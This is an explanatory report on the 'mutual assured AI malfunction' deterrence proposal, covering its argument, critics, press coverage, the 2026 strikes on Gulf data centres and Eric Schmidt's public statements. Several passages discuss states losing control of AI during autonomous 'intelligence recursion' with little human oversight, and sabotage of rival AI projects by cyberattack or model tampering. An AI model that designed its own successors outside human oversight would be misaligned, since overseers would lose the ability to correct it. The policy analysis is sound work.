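# Mutual assured AI malfunction in policy discussion, 2025–2026

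## What the 2025 paper proposed and how its influence can be recognised

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the theory that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, and that the expectation of sabotage deters states from making such a bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power held back from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

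*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its strategy for a world approaching superintelligence has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. MAIM is the deterrence part. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained system) away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness means building a country's own strength through domestic chip factories, military use of AI and laws for AI agents. Governments were already doing much of the second and third parts when the paper came out, and this is the main difficulty in tracing its influence. A ministry that tightens controls on chip exports is doing something the paper recommends, but its officials may never have heard of the paper.

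### Why a rival's project would invite sabotage

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper for general readers, a state close to building superintelligence will either keep control of the system or lose it.

A state that keeps control of superhuman AI may be able to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why rivals would fear this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published that September. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including weapons that cancel nuclear deterrence. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In their example, an American assurance that the system had only peaceful uses would not reassure Russia.

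If a state loses control of its AI, nobody is safe, not even its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors with very little human oversight. They also think a recursion is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become permanent. A recursion could therefore lead to either loss of control or a permanent lead, and it is the activity they most want states to deter.

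The argument does not depend on both threats. A government that regards runaway AI as science fiction still has the first reason to act. In a comment on Hendrycks (2025), *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the paper's launch post on the forum LessWrong, one reader called this a big selling point because a state only has to believe that superintelligence is possible.

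Rivals also need the means to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI development is currently exposed. Frontier systems need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that putting them underground is hard. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could work on all of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money it needs to stay ahead.

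Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that deterrence arises without a treaty because states have both the motive and the means to sabotage rival AI projects. A government that expects to lose its project before completion has much less reason to start a race for monopoly.

Readers of the launch post immediately doubted the premise that states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects. One argued that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data centre campuses. Another expected a state determined to win to put its computers underground and disconnect them from outside networks, so that nobody abroad could tell how close it was to winning. If either is right, the deterrent is weaker than the authors suppose, at least without military force.

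Hendrycks and colleagues are also not entirely clear about whether MAIM exists yet. In the abstract, they write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the executive summary, they write that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the answers to common questions, that the dynamic "may soon exist". Hendrycks and Schmidt used the future tense in their Time opinion article of 6 March 2025, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that MAIM "will become the default regime". The description of what threatened states would do also changed, from "may preventively sabotage" competing projects in the launch post to "may threaten to sabotage" them in a later wording.

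How MAIM's influence can be recognised depends on whether it is a policy or a fact about the world. A policy has to be adopted by someone, which may leave evidence, but a fact like a balance of power needs no government to adopt it, so official silence proves little. The paper seems to present MAIM as both. One LessWrong commenter, who otherwise admired the paper, objected that it presented as inevitable the same things it was recommending.

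### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAD relies on retaliation. Each side keeps weapons that would survive a first strike, and the certainty of a counterattack protects both. MAIM relies instead on pre-emption, with a rival acting before the dangerous AI system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Two requirements of nuclear deterrence therefore do not apply to MAIM. A state does not need a force that can survive an attack and hit back, because it is not waiting for an attack. It also matters little whether the victim can work out who was responsible, since the risk of losing the project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had criticised MAIM on both counts, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they were judging it by the standards of the wrong kind of deterrence. That reply is fair, although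 Hendrycks had blurred the distinction a little in the Time article, where he and Schmidt warned that a destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation".

Under MAD, an attacker loses its cities, which leaves it far worse off than before. Under MAIM, which relies on pre-emption, a state that races and gets caught loses its AI project, but a state that holds back also ends up without one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, objected that if the two outcomes are about equally bad, a state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that racing has further disadvantages. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection even if no sabotage ever came, and by ignoring warnings it would reveal its intentions and justify harsher measures. They add that MAIM can be useful even where it fails to prevent a race, by slowing the racer down and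 steering it away from the riskiest methods. This is a more modest claim than the one in the paper's abstract.

MAIM also has a shorter-term aim than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to give states some years to move to an arrangement that each can verify.

### The escalation ladder and the conditions for stability

An escalation ladder is a ranked list of hostile steps. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with spying on a rival's AI programme, moves up through covert and then open sabotage, and ends with military attack. It is partly a means of communication, because a state that starts with the lower steps can show that it objects and is willing to go further while its rival still has time to stop.

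The authors set several conditions for this to be stable. The steps have to be known in advance, because a government that does not know them may mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja do not insist on exact thresholds. They note that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to test the limit. But they concede that some thresholds are too vague to deter anyone, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) as an example.

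"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them would not kill large numbers of civilians and draw both countries into a wider conflict.

The hardest condition for a government to meet is the one against fortification. In the launch post, Hendrycks says he wants AI companies to be secure against terrorists and their own insiders, but he calls security that could keep out a superpower "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. On this view, a country should deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to enemy action, because a project that nobody can stop frightens the other side into striking early.

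Finally, states would let each other inspect their AI projects enough to confirm that no bid for dominance is under way. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could do some of this inspection by examining a rival's code and reporting only a yes or no on compliance, without revealing secrets. He expects states to demand such access, using their ability to disrupt a project as leverage. He and Khoja therefore describe deterrence as a path towards cooperation. They argue that wary governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it.

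According to the Time article, the United States should make clear that destabilising AI projects will bring a response, expand its capacity for cyberattack, and watch foreign AI programmes more closely.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. Their objections to each help show what an official document would have to contain to be consistent with their position.

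A hands-off strategy would put no restraints on AI developers, chips or models. The authors object that rivals and terrorists could then acquire the same capabilities as everybody else. A moratorium strategy would halt development, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability. They object that militaries want those hazardous capabilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They don't oppose slowing down itself, and a stalemate under MAIM might well delay superintelligence.

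*Superintelligence Strategy* argues hardest against the monopoly strategy, which had official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which was sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. The report's first key recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts government orders at the front of the queue.

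*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more dramatic version of the commission's proposal, in which the project aims at superintelligence and occupies a compound in the desert. The commission wrote of AGI rather than superintelligence, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because it defined AGI as something that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The compound is a more serious addition. A single walled site is an obvious target, whereas the commission was proposing money and priority for an industry that already operates in many places.

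Some of the authors' objections apply better to the compound than to the actual recommendation. In the launch post, Hendrycks argues that a Manhattan Project's data centres would be easy to find, that many researchers at American labs have family in rival nations, that others would fail to get a security clearance, and that guarding everything against a superpower would weaken US competitiveness too much. The central objection applies to both. A government that openly announces a race for decisive advantage gives its rivals reason to expect the worst, and the authors do not believe those rivals would do nothing.

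### Which ideas can serve as evidence

Many measures in the record since March 2025 also appear in the paper, but most of these matches are very weak evidence that the paper influenced them.

A bill on checking where exported chips end up, for example, could have come from several sources, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is one of the later ones. The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the CHIPS and Science Act made domestic chip making federal policy the same year. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself cites RAND's 2024 work on control mechanisms built into chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 report, published four months before the paper, called for stronger enforcement of export controls and proposed a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology.

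The launch post distinguishes between keeping computing power from terrorists or rogue states, which is the paper's focus, and keeping it from powerful nations, which Hendrycks calls only "worth considering". An export control aimed at China is therefore similar to what the paper proposed, but not quite the same.

Better evidence of the paper's influence comes from ideas that few others were proposing: the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, the acceptance that one's own projects should stay vulnerable, and the rejection of a state-run monopoly project. Even these need some care, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic by default, had argued in Time in 2023 for being willing to use force against data centres that break an international ban. A commenter on the launch post pointed out the resemblance, but added that Yudkowsky had not offered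 a graduated series of lesser steps. An official who talks of striking data centres might have got the idea from either source, or from ordinary military planning.

To recognise the paper's influence, the reasons given for a policy matter as much as the policy itself. The argument that a Manhattan Project for AI would invite sabotage because it seeks a monopoly, or that fortifying data centres would alarm rivals, would point to the paper. But a senator may oppose such a project because it would be expensive or because private companies do the job better, and a government may leave its data centres unfortified to save money, without either having accepted MAIM.

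References to the Cold War are even weaker evidence of the paper's influence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the nuclear rivalry and want to deter conflict over AI. But they propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that disruption does less damage. On vulnerability, this is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors advise.

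### Four kinds of finding

Any document can stand in one of four relations to the proposal, and a long document can stand in different relations at different points.

A named use is a document that mentions MAIM or cites the 2025 paper. Named uses are the easiest to establish, but they show only that the writer knew of the idea, since both critics and supporters name it. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation Hendrycks founded, published an endorsement of *Superintelligence Strategy* that urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Because this named use comes from the authors' own side, it is evidence of promotion and doesn't show whether anyone in government was persuaded.

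An unnamed parallel is a document that recommends or argues the same thing without mentioning MAIM or the paper. The commission's recommendation on export controls is an example, but it was made before the paper existed, which shows that a parallel does not prove influence. Assessing influence therefore means checking the dates first, then considering how unusual the shared idea is. If a defence review in 2026 recommended that the Pentagon threaten sabotage against any Chinese superintelligence project and leave American projects open to the same threat, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

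Contrary policy is an official measure or aim that conflicts with what MAIM requires. The Trump administration's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025), opens with a statement by the president that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, also read the plan as treating AI dominance as foundational to national security. Dominance in technology generally is a looser goal than sole control of superintelligence, so the plan conflicts with MAIM in its aims but does not amount to a Manhattan Project. Still, a state that seeks an unchallenged position has not accepted mutual vulnerability. A government that accepted all the paper's claims about sabotage and responded by burying its data centres would also be pursuing contrary policy.

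A text is silent if it discusses the subject, or might be expected to, but does not include the idea. Silence is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a claim about the whole text, so the method is to search all of it for "malfunction", "MAIM", "sabotage", "deter" and "superintelligence". The first two terms should catch any mention by name. "Sabotage" and "deter" are meant to find the idea where it is not named, and "superintelligence" to find discussion of the subject.

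None of the five terms occurs in the text of the commission's Manhattan Project recommendation. In it, the commission proposed a race to AGI, with the funding and procurement rules to run it, but did not discuss how China might respond. This finding covers only that recommendation, and the rest of the report would need a separate search. Nor can it show that anyone ignored the paper, which was published the following March. It does provide a baseline, because it shows that an official call for an AI race could leave out the paper's central problem.

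Keyword searches produce false matches and also miss relevant passages. A search for "deter" also finds "determine" and "deteriorate", and it would find matches in Frelinger and Mueller's work, which describes a different strategy. "Sabotage" may refer to undersea cables. Each match therefore needs to be read in context. None of the five terms would find an official's reference to "disrupting" or "neutralising" a foreign AI programme, so the passages on rival states need to be read even when the search finds nothing. Anyone reporting that a source doesn't mention the idea also has to state what they searched, since a press release, a summary and a full report with annexes can give different results.

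The paper may also have had influence that does not appear in the public record. Governments tend to classify plans for sabotage, and officials may discuss a paper in private meetings without ever citing it, so a search of published documents cannot rule out such influence. Public silence is somewhat stronger evidence against influence here than it would be for most secret policies, because the paper's own conditions require that rivals know the escalation steps, and a threat cannot deter a rival that has not heard it. But the threat is meant for a foreign government, and Washington could deliver it to Beijing privately.

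## Press coverage from March 2025 to late 2026

Reporters covering *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 could focus on its warning against a Manhattan Project for AI or on its mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) proposal, under which states should threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. If the press mostly reported the warning, officials who knew the paper only from the news may never have come across MAIM.

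In a rough comparison of eleven articles from outlets that the authors do not control, the warning against a Manhattan Project appeared in headlines slightly more often than the proposal involving sabotage. The articles themselves mention the two subjects about equally often.

### The first wave

On 5 March, TechCrunch ran the headline "Eric Schmidt argues against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'", which the CAIS Action Fund includes in its list of press coverage. Fortune followed a day later with Nolan (2025), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Nolan had good reason to lead with the warning, because the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had just declared the country "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", and a congressional commission had recommended one the previous November. She explains MAIM under its own subheading near the end of the article,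 mostly by quoting the paper's abstract. The word "sabotage" appears once, in that quotation.

On 7 March, Fortune's technology newsletter ran a shortened version, *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI* (Nusca, 2025). It omitted MAIM and sabotage, leaving the warning followed by a call for widely shared research, transparency and international cooperation. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the paper was arguing for collaboration.

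Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves emphasized sabotage. In their Time article, published on the same day as Nolan's, they wrote that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power" and never mentioned a Manhattan Project. Their paper's abstract introduces MAIM and defines it as preventive sabotage. Reporters and editors therefore seem to have chosen to focus on the Manhattan Project, although the paper's long attack on the idea gave them plenty of material.

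Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), last updated on 17 March, also opens with the warning but goes on to explain MAIM properly. It is the only one of the eleven known to cite outside experts on the paper. These were RAND researchers, who called the theory's assumptions optimistic. They argued that cloud computing leaves few central sites to disable. They also said that states had struggled to tell how far rivals had got with nuclear weapons, and expected progress in software to be even harder to judge.

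Other outlets started with deterrence. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire that gives its articles free to other publishers, introduced MAIM in the second paragraph of its 5 March article, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. In an interview with the foundation, Hendrycks made two points that did not appear in Fortune. He said that he wanted to develop "our ability to do cyber attacks on data centers as a deterrent", and that cutting China off from chips entirely might eventually encourage it to invade Taiwan.

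In *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, on the trade site Maginative, McKay used the phrase "deterrence through sabotage" in the opening sentence and went through the escalation ladder. He added his own objection that AI research is harder to track than a nuclear arsenal, so covert projects might survive.

Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* was the most hostile article. It asked what the authors stood to gain, since Schmidt's company White Stork was developing autonomous drones and Scale AI had signed a Defense Department contract that same week. It argued that governments that believe AI is about to become all-powerful and dangerous will want to buy from the people warning them. But it conceded at the end that sabotaging AI projects "might be a good thing", since it was unclear how the world could ever agree to stop.

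The fullest account was an interview with Hendrycks by Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, for a podcast published on the national security site Lawfare on 20 March (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). Hendrycks thought bombing data centres would be "pretty needless" when a cyberattack could disable the power plant that supplies them. Asked about the paper's timing, he said that AI might become a much bigger political concern within months, and that when people asked what to do there would be "at least something lying around". He also made clear that he was describing a possible future. As far as he knew, China was not yet discussing any of this, because the paper was too new.

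In one interview, Hendrycks explained that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging service, could let China read nearly everything at the leading American AI companies. Frazier naturally took this as a problem to fix, and hoped somebody had told the White House, which had just finished collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. Hendrycks corrected him, saying he was not asking companies to make themselves secure against a superpower. If a well-prepared interviewer could miss this oddest part of the proposal while talking to its author, a busy official reading a news summary probably would too.

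A day later, The Washington Times (2025) reported on another podcast with Hendrycks. The article described the paper's proposal as a deterrence strategy like that of the Cold War, but it did not name MAIM or mention sabotage, so readers could not tell what the deterrent was.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wrote the Washington Examiner commentary, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. He attributed the paper to Schmidt alone. He explained MAIM, including the need for clear thresholds and for data centres away from cities, and recommended that policymakers seriously consider it as a basis for future international agreements. However, he had never fully believed in the nuclear analogy, and he thought the United States could and should lead the race with China close behind.

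### Counting the headlines and the articles

The table includes one more headline, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns Of Nuclear-Level Risks*, from the financial news site Benzinga. TechCrunch and Benzinga count only towards the totals for headlines and the order of names, and The Washington Times counts only towards the totals for articles and the order of names.

| Article | Subject of headline | First author named | Names MAIM | Reports the case against a Manhattan Project | Outside expert on the paper |
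|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, 5 March | Manhattan Project | Schmidt | – | – | – |
| Daily Caller News Foundation, 5 March | New Cold War | Hendrycks | Yes | No | None |
| Nolan, Fortune, 6 March | Manhattan Project | Schmidt | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nusca, Fortune newsletter, 7 March | Manhattan Project | Schmidt | No | Yes | None |
| Benzinga, undated | Nuclear-level risks | Schmidt | – | – | – |
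| Gizmodo, undated | MAIM | Schmidt | Yes | Yes | None |
| McKay, Maginative, undated | MAIM | Hendrycks | Yes | Yes | None |
| Semafor, 17 March | Manhattan Project | Schmidt | Yes | Yes | RAND |
| Frazier and colleagues, Lawfare, 20 March | National security | Hendrycks | Yes | Yes | None |
| The Washington Times, 21 March | – | Hendrycks | No | No | None |
| Washington Examiner, undated | MAIM | Schmidt | Yes | No | None |

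Of the ten headlines, four are about a Manhattan Project, three are about mutual malfunction and three are about neither. None contains the word "sabotage". One of the four Manhattan Project headlines is from a Fortune newsletter that is a shortened version of Fortune's own article, and excluding it leaves three headlines in each group.

Of the nine articles, seven name MAIM and describe the sabotage it relies on, and six report the warning against a Manhattan Project. The hypothesis that the press mainly reported the warning is therefore wrong for the articles' content and only weakly supported by their headlines. It fits the general business and news outlets better when judged by prominence, since Fortune and Semafor both put the warning first and mentioned MAIM later or, in the newsletter, not at all.

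The sample of eleven pieces is small and not random. It leaves out television and nearly all of the foreign press, and one more headline on either side could change the result.

Hendrycks is the paper's first author, but seven of the eleven press pieces name Schmidt first. Semafor, Gizmodo and the Washington Examiner do not name Hendrycks, and Semafor calls Schmidt's co-authors "two AI industry bosses", although Hendrycks runs a nonprofit.

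### What reporters said about its prospects

Two outlets guessed at the paper's influence and came to opposite conclusions, though neither quoted an official. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that "the national security establishment seems to be listening". It cited Hendrycks, who said that people in national security easily understood that AI capabilities could serve both civilian and military ends and had become more receptive to thinking about the risks. This was an author's impression of his audience, and it concerned AI risk in general more than MAIM. Gizmodo thought the warnings were "not likely to have much impact" because President Trump was dropping his predecessor's safety guidelines and pushing for American dominance in AI.

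Press coverage can show who paid attention to the paper in its first weeks, and to which version, but it cannot show that anyone with authority changed a decision because of it unless a reporter finds such a person and asks.

The idea stayed in the news for a while because Schmidt kept talking about it, though not always under its original name. In June 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* on a Washington keynote in which Schmidt imagined a country about six months behind in AI. Expecting never to catch up, the country would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centres. Goldman called the doctrine "Mutual AI Malfunction" and traced it to a 2021 book by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. However, the 2025 paper describes itself as introducing the concept, and Fortune had reported the same three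 months earlier. The Week's undated explainer, *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?*, quotes the Time article's sentence about threatened sabotage. Coverage sometimes mentioned the idea without naming it or the paper, which makes it harder to trace.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, almost exactly a year after the paper appeared, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, but accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit it. Iran's Fars News Agency said the strike was deliberate, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributed the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The attacks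 interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) called Iran's attacks the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* presented the attacks as less new, because Russia and Ukraine had both treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war.

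In April, a second strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, according to the AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. Early that month, an Iranian spokesman released a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Kahn says the campus is planned to be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

A state had bombed data centres and threatened a major AI site by name, nine months after Schmidt described something like this on stage. A search of the 2026 news found only one article that connects the attacks with MAIM, though the search was not exhaustive and may have missed others. The article, by Kutuzov on the business site Oninvest, reads as a short history of superweapons, from a 1941 Robert Heinlein story through MAD to the 2025 paper. Kutuzov names and explains MAIM, notes that its authors thought physical strikes unlikely,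 and then turns to the drones. Kahn and the RUSI researchers discuss at length why Iran would attack a data centre, but their articles do not mention MAIM.

Other reporters may have left the paper out because they judged it irrelevant to the attacks. The RUSI researchers suggest that Iran may have wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American technology companies, to affect or learn about military computing, or to disrupt daily life. Kahn stresses the military link, because the Pentagon runs some of its work on Amazon's servers. None of these motives involves stopping a bid for superintelligence. Iran was already at war, and it hit buildings that served banks and taxi firms in neighbouring countries. Kutuzov doubts that the American or Israeli military would keep its combat AI there. His comparison fits the method of attack but not the motive, so the other reporters' silence is weak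 evidence that they had forgotten the paper.

The attacks bear on one of MAIM's premises, that data centres are easy to disable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that knocking out some of the cooling equipment could take a site fully offline. But the RUSI researchers report that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, the kind of resilience the RAND critics had in mind. A training run that fills a whole campus is much harder to move than a bank's software, so Amazon's example is weak evidence about the resilience of a superintelligence project.

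Journalists looking for someone who had predicted the attacks could credit analysts with a more exact forecast. An article on Scroll.in names the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose analysts warned weeks before the war that adversaries who used to hit pipelines and refineries would turn to data centres and fibre-optic cables.

Commentators also drew lessons that went against the paper's advice on fortification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Kahn quotes, suggested that building in the Gulf might mean "missile defense on data centers". Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, called for mirrored systems that could switch to a backup outside the war zone within minutes. Commercial cloud services in the Gulf differ from a superintelligence project, but nobody in this debate seems to have asked whether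 protecting data centres could be destabilising.

### Nuclear comparisons without MAIM

By late 2026 comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were common in commentary on US-China rivalry, and writers could make them without drawing on the 2025 paper. In August the security site War on the Rocks published *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control and opens with the 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a nuclear test ban. A September commentary in RealClear, *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026), rejected the comparison. According to its summary line, a balance of power will not bring AI competition to a plateau. MAIM depends on such a balance, so Moratto's position conflicts with it even if he did not have the paper in mind.

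*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the law and security site Just Security on 17 November, presents mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice for both countries. This is closer to the conclusion of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who also want restraint and expect the threat of sabotage to produce it.

None of these three commentaries mentions MAIM in its headline or summary, though any of them might discuss it in the body. The omission suggests that MAIM had not become the standard name for deterrence between AI powers, since editors could expect readers to recognise a standard name in a headline.

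## Eric Schmidt's co-authorship and what the authors did next

Most reporters who covered *Superintelligence Strategy* named Eric Schmidt before Dan Hendrycks, its first author. Officials had even more reason to notice Schmidt, who had been advising the US government on technology since the Obama administration. He was the obvious person to present mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to government officials in person.

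### Schmidt's standing in Washington

Schmidt was chief executive of Google, then its executive chairman and later a technical adviser. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. There he helped write rules for the use of AI in war, which required testing, limits on where and for how long the military could use the systems, and human oversight. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), Schmidt recalled that the Pentagon adopted these rules as its guidelines.

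Schmidt had less success as the first chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. In 2021 the commission recommended a small White House council to coordinate technology policy. In the *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), prepared for a House hearing that April, he complained that the council still did not exist. Proposals in a nonprofit's paper were likely to be harder to get adopted, since even an official commission chaired by Schmidt had failed with this one.

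Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to continue the commission's work. The project ran the June 2025 expo where he imagined a country bombing its rival's data centre. Goldman reported that defence officials attended, so some may have heard the idea from Schmidt himself.

Critics see a conflict of interest in Schmidt's defence investments, chiefly the drone company White Stork. In *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful*, Gizmodo advised readers to remember that technology leaders who warn about AI are also selling the solution. Schmidt has been open about his defence work in general terms. He told a TED audience in April 2025 that he had done a lot of military work and was still doing it.

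His other investments complicate the charge. By March 2026 he also owned part of a rocket company and had started a data centre company with friends, he said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). A drone maker may profit when governments fear a rival's AI, but a data centre owner gains little from a doctrine that leaves data centres open to sabotage. The charge fits his energy advice better, since he told the House hearing that he was investing in fusion power and urged the government in his written testimony to make fusion a national priority.

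### Two audiences in one week

On 9 April 2025, about a month after the paper came out, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said in his *Opening Statement* (2025) that the hearing came from a talk Schmidt had given at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, his book with Henry Kissinger. Guthrie had left the talk thinking that all of Congress should hear Schmidt.

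Schmidt's written testimony does not mention MAIM or the paper, and the words "malfunction", "sabotage", "superintelligence", "deter" and "deterrence" do not appear in it. The closest passage lists risks from China, including the theft of intellectual property, "modification of systems", a Chinese monopoly and "preparatory attacks". These resemble steps on the paper's escalation ladder, but Schmidt presented them only as things China might do to the United States and did not suggest that either country could deter the other.

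Schmidt's testimony came close to contradicting *Superintelligence Strategy* on one point. The paper treats fully autonomous AI research as an activity that states should deter, and Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that disrupting a rival's large-scale version "would clearly be warranted". Schmidt wrote that "the real magic will occur" when systems can train themselves on data they generate, and he expected AI to write and improve its own code without human intervention. He warned elsewhere in the testimony that humans must stay in control, but he did not say that this kind of research might provoke an attack.

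Schmidt told the committee that superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that it was "crucial that America get there first". He warned that if China got there first, the global balance of power would change in ways that Americans could neither predict nor deal with. He did not mention the paper's argument that the same fear would give China equal reason to stop an American project.

In Time that March, Schmidt and Hendrycks called offence "likely the best defense", meaning a credible threat of cyberattack. In April, a congressman asked Schmidt about Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. According to the U.S. House record, he recommended "more offense, not more defense", but this time he meant "invest, invest, invest to stay ahead".

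Schmidt did support measures that overlap with the paper's nonproliferation and competitiveness parts. He praised the restrictions on chip sales to China and called domestic chip production a matter of national security, though both were American policy before the paper appeared. He came closest to its deterrence part when he asked the government to find out, "at the secret and top secret level", what China was doing in AI. The parallel is weak because, although MAIM requires good intelligence on rival projects, almost any policy towards China does too.

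Neither Schmidt nor Wang mentioned MAIM or the paper in their opening statements or their answers to the first eleven members. The hearing was about energy, and the committee does not oversee the military, which partly explains the omission. But Schmidt did talk about Taiwan, drone swarms and Chinese cyberattacks. Guthrie had one of Schmidt's *Foreign Affairs* articles in front of him, Gary Palmer had read *Genesis*, and Doris Matsui had read Schmidt's testimony, but none of the three asked about the paper he had published the month before.

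The same week, Schmidt did discuss sabotage in a TED talk, which TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist lists as "The AI revolution is underhyped". In Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he casts the interviewer as the good guy, who leads the race and is close to superintelligence, and himself as the villain, who is six months behind. The villain knows that he will never catch up, because AI speeds up its own improvement. He tries to steal the leader's code and then to plant spies, but the leader's security is too good. He then tries to tamper with the leader's model, and when that fails too, his next choice is to bomb the data centre.

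Schmidt then told the audience that such conversations were already "occurring around nuclear opponents" and that "legitimate people" considered pre-emption the only solution. He did not name them or say whether any worked in government. He also said that society had no language for the problem and that foreign policy specialists had not thought about it, though a month earlier he had co-authored a paper that named the problem and proposed an answer.

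Schmidt's talk described the danger of an AI race but not how the threat of sabotage could make one safer. The villain attacks because he is about to lose, and Schmidt never suggested that the leader might slow down for fear of being attacked. He then recalled Kissinger's view that war with China would probably start by accident, as the First World War had.

In an undated article, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, quotes Schmidt as alarmed that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". MAIM may have been his attempt to supply one if he said this before March 2025, but if he said it later, he can't have thought MAIM was enough.

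### Schmidt in 2026

Schmidt discussed superintelligence at length at two public events in March 2026, and did not bring up sabotage or deterrence at either.

At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in 2026, Schmidt reused an example from his TED talk, in which a company with a thousand researchers switches on a million AI ones. The TED version had led to the villain and his bomb, but this time no rival tried to intervene. Schmidt went on instead to what he called the San Francisco consensus, the belief among people he knew there that superintelligence would arrive within two or three years. According to the Singju Post, he said, "I want to win the AI race", and that the country should do whatever that takes. He was careful to call China a competitor and not an enemy.

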